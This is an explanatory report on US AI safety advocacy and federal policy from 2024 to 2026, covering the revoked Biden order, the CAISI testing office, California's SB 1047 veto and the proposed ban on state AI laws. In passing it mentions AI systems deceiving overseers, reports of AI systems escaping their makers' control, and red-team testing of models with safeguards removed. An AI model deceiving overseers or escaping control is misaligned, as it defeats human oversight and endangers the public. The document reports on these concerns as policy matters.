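# AI safety advocacy in the United States after the 2024 election

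## What the 2024 election changed for AI safety groups

In the United States, a small set of nonprofit AI safety groups presses government to guard against severe harm from advanced AI, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and systems that escape human control. They often work with consumer, privacy, labour and child-protection organisations, which have other main concerns. Until the end of 2024, the safety groups had a federal policy to build on. President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, the Commerce Department had set up an office to test AI models, and the groups could hope that Congress would eventually write both into law. In November 2024, Donald Trump won the presidency and Republicans won both houses of Congress. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump repealed it on his first day in office.

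### The 2023 order and its revocation

Executive Order 14110 covered many subjects, but section 4.2 mattered most to safety groups. In the official text in the Federal Register (2023), Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant, roughly, a general-purpose model good enough at certain tasks to pose a serious risk to national security or public health. Examples in the definition include making it much easier for non-experts to produce biological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A company had to report on:

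- training runs under way or planned, and the physical and digital security around them
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, and what the company had done in response.

The tests were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body. Until NIST wrote that guidance, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

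Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Most later bills use the higher figure to define a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. A cluster at that threshold, running at full capacity, would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Biden based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents make demands of industry for national defence. Section 4.2 required companies to give the government information, but it did not require them to obtain a licence or give the government power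 to block a model's release.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. It was one of 78 entries on the list in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), whose statement of purpose does not mention AI. He gave his reason more plainly that December in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he called Biden's order "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry".

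The revocation ended the instruction to the Commerce Secretary, and with it the basis of the reporting duty, but it did not by itself undo what agencies had already done under the order. Trump addressed those actions three days later in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). He declared it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind anything the advisers found to be an obstacle to the policy, so far as the law allowed. He gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

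Much survived, at least for the moment. Neither order mentioned the testing office, which the Commerce Department had founded as the US AI Safety Institute. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has called it CAISSI since autumn 2026. The revocation list also omitted Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, although the memorandum carried out a section of the revoked order. Trump did tell his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind. The Defense Production Act also remained law, so a later president could make the same demand of developers.

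Congress had put nothing comparable in place. Kraus's *AI Policy Weekly #77*, a 2025 newsletter from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, lists the AI-related laws that Congress had passed since December 2023. They dealt with matters such as defence programmes, nuclear permitting and non-consensual intimate images. The newsletter lists a bipartisan bill for federal oversight of frontier models among those that never passed. The groups' main federal gain had therefore depended on presidential action alone, so the next president was able to remove it without Congress.

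### The AI Action Plan

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had ordered, on 23 July 2025. Its three pillars are faster innovation, more infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Safety groups found more to like in it than people had expected after the January orders.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), kept in full by the policy archive AGORA, acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". In response, it proposed a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control of AI systems, and resistance to attack. On evaluations, the plan called for federal testing guidelines, secure testbeds and meetings of agencies and researchers at least twice a year, and it gave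 CAISI the lead in examining frontier models for national security risks. The biosecurity chapter relied more on mandatory rules. Institutions that take federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the government would enforce this rather than accept the institutions' word.

The alarming part of America's AI Action Plan came first, under a heading about red tape. The White House called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", whether state or federal. Agencies were to find and repeal rules that hindered AI. The Federal Trade Commission's Biden-era investigations were to be reviewed for theories of liability that burdened AI innovation, and the Federal Communications Commission was to examine whether state AI rules interfered with its own powers. The budget office was to ensure that agencies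 with discretionary AI funding considered a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limited funding where the state's rules might make it less effective. The same passage says states may still pass "prudent laws", but it defines neither "prudent" nor "burdensome".

Opponents said the funding clause amounted to the failed ban on state AI laws, according to Route Fifty's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets states with 'burdensome' regulations* (2025). That slightly overstates the similarity, because a ban would have stopped states from enforcing their laws, whereas the clause left the laws in force and put only AI-related discretionary funds at risk. Still, a legislature that cannot tell which laws count as burdensome may decide to pass no AI laws.

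Americans for Responsible Innovation, a large safety group, responded more warmly to Trump's AI plan than the plan's emphasis on deregulation would suggest. In *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, the group's policy director, Brandie Nonnecke, praised the interpretability research and the testing for chemical and biological risks, and saw much of the plan as part of an emerging bipartisan consensus. She objected to the funding clause, which could punish states for stronger safety or transparency rules, and to a requirement that the government buy only "objective" language models. She also compared the evaluation programme to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. That comparison was too generous, because drug companies need approval before they can sell a medicine and the plan's evaluation chapter contains no such condition. The national security tests were also to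 take place "in partnership with" developers. None of the provisions that safety groups liked restored the duty to report.

### How Washington can override the states

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, would restrain state legislatures more directly than the funding clause. If Congress reserved rules on high-risk AI to itself, Colorado could no longer enforce the Colorado AI Act. The law firm Fenwick, in *Trump Administration Releases Sweeping AI Action Plan*, listed that act among existing state and city laws and interpreted the plan as a sign that the administration might move towards preemption.

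How much state law a federal standard displaces depends on its form. A federal floor sets a minimum but allows stricter state laws, as the federal minimum wage does. A federal ceiling bars states from going further than the federal standard. If Congress required developers to publish safety plans and made that rule a ceiling, states could not also require audits. Legislators can limit this preemption of state law with a carve-out, which exempts certain state laws, such as those that protect children.

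A moratorium bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set period, whether or not a federal rule replaces them. The leading example is the ten-year ban in Trump's 2025 budget bill, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1, according to Engadget's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets state regulation and 'ideological bias'*.

Two kinds of bill matter because they tend to pass. The first is the reconciliation bill, a budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes. The 2025 budget bill was one, so Republicans, with 53 seats, could pass it without Democratic votes. The second is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law on defence policy. Members of Congress attach unrelated provisions to it because it usually passes. Kraus notes that the acts for fiscal 2024 and 2025 contained several AI-related programmes, including one for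 tabletop exercises on cyber threats.

### The California veto

After Republicans won control of Washington, AI safety groups could not count on Democratic states to regulate AI instead. On 29 September 2024, five weeks before the election, California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if their models caused harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). It would also have required developers to be able to switch off models under their control.

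In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. The first argument is weaker than it looks, because a law that misses some dangerous models can still be worth having for the ones it covers. The second is a real disagreement about method, since Wiener's bill regulated the making of powerful models and Newsom preferred to regulate their uses.

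Early on, the letter also notes that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which a governor of either party would have had to weigh.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 without denying the danger or the state's right to act. He wrote that a California-only approach might be justified, "especially absent federal action by Congress". But he cited the US AI Safety Institute, which was then developing national security guidance, as an example of the evidence-based approach he wanted. Within four months the future of that federal work was in doubt, which removed part of his case for waiting. Three of the bill's supporters, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, had already promised to try again in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create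 first-in-nation AI safety measures* reported that Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that advises lawmakers, expected other states to copy the bill or write something similar.

### The groups and their money

The organisations that had to respond were few and mostly young. The fullest account of them is *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* ("AIS" stands for AI safety), published in September 2025 by a former employee of the Center for AI Policy. It is both an insider's view and an appeal for donations.

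Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), led by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, has the largest team. It aims to advise Washington on AI policy in general, covering both present and catastrophic harms. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant to ARI of $3 million over two years. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The aggregator site Longterm Wiki lists the Omidyar Network and Inclusive Abundance Action as other ARI funders and reports that the group takes no corporate money.

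The AI Policy Network has lobbied Congress since early 2024 on the national security risks of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, leads its lobbying. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also makes national security arguments, and concentrates on how to verify where advanced chips are and how to strengthen the agency that enforces export rules. It has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker whose main donor is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

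Secure AI Project helps draft and pass safety bills in state legislatures. In 2025 it was looking for individual donors to fund its next two years. Encode, formerly Encode Justice, began as a youth movement and still does some grassroots work. It works on state bills, the NDAA and executive policy, and has received a fairly large grant from the Future of Life Institute and a smaller one from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Future of Life Institute also has a lobbying arm, and most of its money comes from a very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

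Two more groups work mainly on opinion and ideas. The Alliance for Secure AI, run by Brendan Steinhauser, started in June 2025 to inform the public, policymakers and journalists about advanced AI, according to International Business Times' *Shifting the Narrative*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a donor-supported nonprofit in Berkeley, has a governance team that designs international agreements to halt the development of superintelligent AI, a bigger demand than any other group on this list makes.

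The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025. It had spent two years asking Congress for a licensing system in which independent auditors would evaluate advanced models, and its staff had held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides. When the usual donors declined, its director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed for help and warned that without new money the organisation had 30 days left. It closed for lack of funding, according to the closure notice in Kraus's newsletter.

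It is harder to tell why the money ran out. The former employee concedes that the group hired too fast, put people in the wrong roles and lost two founding members early, but also blames donors who prefer research to lobbying. After talking to people who knew the funders, the former employee gave the group's failings more weight. The post estimates that direct advocacy received about $20 million a year, out of some $800 million spent on all AI safety work. Both figures are rough because many grants never become public. Tax law explains part of the gap, because gifts to the type of nonprofit that may lobby without tight limits are not deductible, and many foundations cannot make them at all. Some readers of the post suspected that donors with a stake in AI companies avoid funding groups that press those companies. The former employee doubted this and thought it more likely that some large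 donors have greater trust in the companies.

### Three ways to respond

With so little money and no friendly majority in Washington, the groups could start by defending what the revocation had left in place, especially the testing office. They had allies in this. After reports of layoffs at the office in February 2025, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Fortune (2025) that closing it would not make American companies more competitive. But even a successful defence would only preserve an office that had no power to compel anyone.

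AI safety groups could shift their efforts to the states. In California, Scott Wiener's bill had passed both houses of the legislature before the governor vetoed it. A state law would bind companies, but a governor could veto the next bill too, and Congress, which the groups' opponents had better hopes of influencing, could preempt any law that passed.

A third option was to recast the case for Republicans, with less talk of AI harms in general and more of China, terrorism and national security. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) was doing so within two months of the inauguration. Its March 2025 comments to the White House defended the AI Safety Institute as a means to protect national security that could inform the White House about dangerous capabilities and examine foreign models. A group with enough staff could pursue all three options at once. The third had a drawback, however.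 The Center for AI Policy's former employee noted that, with that group gone, no advocacy organisation was wholly devoted to catastrophic risk and willing to present it to Congress in those terms, "rather than in more immediately palatable language".

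## Keeping a federal office that tests AI models

The testing office that Trump's first orders left alone belongs to NIST, the standards body inside the Commerce Department. Its latest name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name has changed more than the core work, which is examining AI models, sometimes before their public release, for abilities that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. Developers provide their models by agreement, and the office cannot demand a model, delay its release or fine its developer.

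Safety groups still thought the office was worth defending. Officials who have never examined a frontier model are poorly prepared to write rules for one, and Congress could more easily add powers to a working office than build a new one in a hurry after an accident.

### The renaming of June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first change of name on 3 June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The duties listed below his remarks were milder. CAISI was to:

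- make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security
- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards
- compare American and foreign AI systems and follow the state of international competition
- search adversaries' AI systems for security flaws, foreign influence and back doors (hidden means of access or control)
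- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

Much of this work began before the office was renamed. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the Biden-era office as trying to understand and define the risks of AI and giving guidance on reducing them. Nextgov expected the renamed office to pay more attention to AI's commercial potential while continuing to evaluate safety and vulnerabilities.

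The department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". For safety groups, "demonstrable" was the most important new word. Testers can already check whether a model gives useful help with a dangerous chemical, but it is much harder to demonstrate in advance that a future model would deceive its overseers. Biden's order had named that danger, and the new list left it out. CAISI could still study deception, since the three fields are only examples, but it had not been instructed to.

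Lutnick also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government. The office would now both look for dangers in American models and help argue against foreign rules on them, an uncomfortable combination even if different people do the two jobs.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Americans for Responsible Innovation was more positive. Its response, published in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties, industry and the public. Carvao's interpretation fits Lutnick's remarks better, while the group's is closer to the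 list of duties. The group also had a reason to be generous, because it wanted to protect the office and had little to gain from publicly accusing Lutnick of ruining it.

NIST later also removed "safety" from the name of a related body, the AI Safety Consortium, which it had founded in 2024 to collect advice on measurement from companies, universities and other organisations. About a year after CAISI's renaming, the body became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The consortium had grown from about 200 members to about 280, but NIST had never published records of its meetings or achievements, so it is hard to tell what was lost in the change. Its six new working groups include one on risks and impacts and another on chemical and biological security.

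### The arguments for keeping it

The campaign to protect the office began before the election. In October 2024 Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, organised a letter asking Congress to write the institute into law by the end of the year. More than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Congress did not do so, but the letter aligned leading developers with the people who wanted to test their models.

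The companies probably had practical reasons. Government scientists know things about weapons that a private company cannot easily learn, and one technical office is easier to deal with than several security agencies. A testing office without legal powers also poses little threat to them.

After Trump took office, the groups changed their vocabulary, as Americans for Responsible Innovation did in its March 2025 comments to the White House. Three months later, the group's two themes, dangerous capabilities and foreign models, appeared in Lutnick's list. The comments may have influenced him, but an administration preoccupied with China could have written the same list without them.

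The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI more work of this kind. CAISI was to lead national security tests of frontier models, and to build and update those tests with security agencies and research institutions. It was also to assess the dangers of using adversaries' AI systems in American infrastructure and elsewhere in the economy. The White House wanted it to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. The same small staff had to do this study and the tests for weapons capabilities, though a safety researcher might care only about the weapons tests.

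The groups can claim some credit for the office's survival, though it is hard to say how much. They argued for keeping it early on and chose arguments that Republicans could accept. But developers wanted the office too, and because it had no power over them, hardly anyone had a strong reason to close it.

### Testing by agreement

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It already worked with Anthropic and OpenAI, and had renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan.

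A developer that takes part gives CAISI access to a model before release, and often supplies a version with some or all of its safeguards removed. Testers who saw only the model's refusals would underestimate the danger, because a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still contain detailed information about them, which a user could obtain by getting past the refusals. Specialists from other agencies can join the evaluation through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. CAISI may also continue to assess a model after its release.

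By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, which is good evidence that testing continued under the new name. The evidence that testing made models safer is much weaker, because CAISI cited "voluntary product improvements" in its announcement without giving examples or saying how often developers fixed a fault or delayed a release as a result.

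### The executive order of 2 June 2026

By then the White House was preparing a second testing arrangement, focused more on hacking than on the rest of CAISI's work. In April, Anthropic had offered its new model Mythos only to selected partners, so they could strengthen their defences before wider release. Frontier models had become good at finding old, unnoticed flaws in important software, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes the resulting worry that attackers would also use these models.

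Trump nearly signed an order on the subject in May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House invited AI executives to the ceremony, then cancelled it after a night of pressure from Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". "Doomers" is a hostile name for people who fear an AI catastrophe. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to get in the way of America's lead over China. Sacks's remark suggests that opponents saw the safety groups' influence in the draft, but he had an obvious reason to say so whether or not it was true.

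Trump signed a revised order privately twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. Section 3 contains the testing arrangement. In the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a classified set of benchmarks, or standard tests, for the cyber capabilities of AI models.
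2. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
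5. The developer and the government may together choose those partners, who use the model early to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure such as power or banking systems.

The 30 days therefore come before a model is released to a small group of partners, which may happen well before its public release. Trump also ruled out using section 3 to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models, and a company can ignore the arrangement without breaking any law.

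Biden's order used computing power as its threshold, while Trump's uses what a model can do, which partly meets Newsom's objection to selecting models by size. But Trump's order counts only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

The order does not mention CAISI. It gives the government's newest testing process to an intelligence agency and two other departments, although safety groups and companies had spent two years building support for the office at Commerce. The three lead agencies must consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, among other officials, and they could still borrow CAISI's testers.

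The May draft was less ambitious than the fight over it suggests. Like the signed order, it was voluntary and ruled out licensing. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text almost identical to a copy of the draft that Politico published on 22 May. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), identified two notable differences. The draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, which some in the industry had wanted to cut to 14, and it would have had the lead agencies consult the director of NIST directly, rather than through the Secretary of Commerce. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had won a delay and then "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

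Lennett quotes two critics who objected to the order for opposite reasons. Senator Bernie Sanders said that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntary character a fiction and feared that officials would use it to gain wider control over AI. Sanders was right in that the order creates no legal duties. Thierer's worry has some basis despite the ban on licensing, since the government can put pressure on companies in other ways. In the same month, the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic after a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). After that, a developer may not feel entirely free to refuse an invitation from the NSA.

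Secrecy is a separate problem for developers, and outsiders have even less information. Lawyers writing in WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, point out that developers will see the government's assessments only "as appropriate", that officials have no deadline for answering developers, and that a company has little means of challenging a designation based on classified evidence.

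The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. Two days later the White House said the framework was final but would not disclose its contents, who had seen them or when companies would begin to use them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials scheduled a discussion with the industry for the next day. They had still not published the framework when CBS News returned to the subject in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the text, outsiders cannot tell what a company has promised when it says it takes part.

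### The codification bill and the budget

No law requires CAISI to exist, so a commerce secretary can rename it, move its staff or shut it down. The groups had wanted a statute since 2024 for that reason. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, offered one in 2026. The House Science Committee approved his bill unanimously, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. Obernolte was also working on a broader package that would write the office into law and preempt many state AI laws, which made the office's legal status part of the bargaining over preemption.

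The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would require NIST to maintain a Center for AI Security and Innovation, a fourth name for the office. Its director would make voluntary agreements with developers and run classified and unclassified evaluations for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Within 180 days, NIST would publish a definition of the frontier systems the center covers, unlike the NSA's threshold, which is secret. The director would take part in any interagency White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

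The protection would be limited, since the director would have no regulatory power and the section would expire after five years. Testing would remain voluntary, whereas a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make it mandatory. If a company gave the centre information about an activity, no federal or state government could use that information to regulate the activity, and the centre could not publish it without the company's consent. Those terms would encourage companies to be frank, but they would also prevent a state attorney general from acting on a dangerous test result that a developer had shared.

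The bill sets no fixed term for the director, does not limit dismissal, and leaves publication of evaluations to the director's judgement. Even if the bill had already been law in 2026, the administration could still have fired one CAISI director, lost another and stopped publishing reports, as it did that year.

Congress had provided up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026. Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Obernolte called the figure "insufficient" for the centre's duties and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. The bill would also let the centre hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal pay rules. Obernolte proposed lifting that cap but withdrew the proposal. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he too favoured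 more money and promised to work on the amount.

CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026), which implies a British budget of around $80 million. Obernolte's bill would bring CAISI to a quarter of that, while his withdrawn amendment would have taken it past the British institute. OpenAI had also asked policymakers for more money and support for the office by August 2026, so the lack of funds cannot be explained simply by companies wanting a weak tester, at least in OpenAI's case. Republicans and Democrats on the committee agreed that the office should exist but did not settle how much money it needed to do its job.

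### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026, after reports that AI systems had escaped their makers' control, Trump asked AI companies for what he called "tremendous self-policing". On 29 September, he and a group of technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories included the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an approving article on a conservative site. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI.

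Each company promised internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and use. The controls must cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and must stop models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an independent outside auditor would each assess whether the controls worked, and an independent board committee would receive the reports and see that the company corrected any problems.

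These promises cover more than the June order, which deals only with cyber capabilities and not with how companies supervise their models. But they are voluntary, and the administration has not explained how it will check that companies keep them. RedState's writer, who had worked in regulated medical industries for 30 years, noticed that the accord contained no standards for auditors to apply. Without a standard, two auditors could examine the same controls and reach opposite conclusions, and a company could choose the more lenient auditor.

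None of the four commitments involves CAISI. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked the Associated Press what role government testing would play if companies set up their own evaluations or hired outside firms. Since a company can restrict or dismiss an auditor it pays, one answer is that CAISI could test the models and check the auditors' work, though the White House has not given it that job. A company can also refuse to work with CAISI, but it cannot replace CAISI with a more lenient government office.

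On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order promoting "super intelligence" as the term for the new generation of AI. NIST's general page on its AI work is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), and CAISI took its current name that autumn. The models CAISI tests had become more capable, but the new name does not specify what the office may do.

The following Sunday, 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate government efforts to keep America ahead. Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force* names its four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. The force also manages government dealings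 with AI companies, public interest groups, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, objected that choosing Clayton and Michael made model safety a national security matter, to be decided in secret and at the executive's discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's presence partly answers this, because his commission enforces consumer protection law. Still, Toh identified a real drawback of the argument safety groups had made to Republicans since early 2025, that testing AI was a national security task. Governments usually keep the results of such work secret.

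### CAISI's troubles in 2026

CAISI could not keep a director. The Commerce Department hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, took over that month and resigned three months later. The department confirmed his departure without giving a reason. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director while keeping his NIST post. In November, CAISI still had no permanent director, and other staff had also left.

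Control of the office was also shifting toward the White House. In October 2026 the administration was planning to transfer three senior CAISI officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report from The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited the two men to manage CAISI jointly around the time of the April dismissal. In November two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

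Some critics fear that political appointees will alter or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that officials closer to Trump could win the office more attention and perhaps more money. The case for greater influence is plausible. An office with $10 million and an acting director had little influence in Washington, and a warning about a dangerous model is more useful if it reaches someone who can act on it. But CAISI could gain that access without giving up its separate chain of command. Obernolte's bill would let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council while the office stayed at NIST. An informal arrangement makes it harder for Congress to find out who asked for a change to a report.

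CAISI had already stopped releasing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. There might be an innocent explanation, such as classified evidence or a shortage of staff. Whatever the cause, the office lost much of its value to people outside government, because a state legislator, a hospital choosing an AI system or a safety group preparing testimony cannot use unpublished test results.

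The campaign to keep the office therefore succeeded in a narrow sense. The office and the agreements that let its staff examine unreleased models remain, but departures have weakened the team and there is no public count of evaluations later than May. Some technical work still reaches the public through partners. On 28 October the AI company Scale released DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from Scale's collaboration with CAISI. Agencies can use it to run their own tests, but it does not replace CAISI's reports on what particular models had done, which were still missing in November.

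## The 2025 fight over a ten-year ban on state AI laws

Safety groups began 2025 hoping to win in state legislatures some of what they had lost in Washington. House Republicans tried to prevent this. Late on Sunday 11 May, the House Energy and Commerce Committee released its part of Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It included a clause that would bar states and localities from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years, according to Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025).

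Congress has often replaced state rules with a national one, as it did for trucking in 1994. The 2025 proposal would have suspended state AI rules without replacing them, which Congress had hardly ever done before, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

### What the House clause would have stopped

The House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that two late changes to the moratorium exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties and limited the ban to AI "entered into interstate commerce". The second change excluded very little, since companies sell almost every commercial model across state lines.

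States could still have passed AI laws, but they could not have enforced them, and the ban also covered laws already in force. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a list of examples in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. It includes:

- Colorado's requirement that developers and users of high-risk AI take reasonable care to prevent discrimination
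- a California law that makes developers disclose what data they trained their models on
- a Utah law that makes certain businesses tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI
- laws that let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, and a Montana law against deepfakes in elections
- Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers against imitations of their voices
- rules in Maryland and New Hampshire on how state agencies use AI.

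Cantwell's list contains no frontier safety law, because no state had one yet, but the clause would have made such a law useless. According to MultiState's *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?*, states could have kept laws that removed obstacles to AI or simplified permits, and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. They could not have imposed special requirements on the design, performance, documentation or legal liability of AI models. A law that orders developers to write safety plans and test for dangerous capabilities consists almost entirely of such requirements.

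### Why Republicans used a budget bill

As an ordinary bill, the moratorium would have needed at least seven Democratic votes in the Senate. The budget bill needed none. It also contained the president's tax cuts, so a Republican who disliked the AI clause would have had to hold up the whole package to stop it. Few people looked closely at first. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, voted for the bill and then admitted on 3 June that she had not known the clause was in its 940 pages, as Nguyen reports in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*.

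Because Republicans were trying to pass the bill without Democrats, they had few votes to spare. If all 47 Senate Democrats voted to remove the clause, they would need only four of the 53 Republicans to join them. The clause also had to satisfy the Byrd rule, which bars provisions with too little effect on the budget from reconciliation bills. The Senate parliamentarian decides which provisions comply. Jason Van Beek, a former Senate aide who lobbies for the Future of Life Institute, told Obsolete that he had thought the moratorium was too obviously a policy measure to survive this test. He and others were unprepared when it did.

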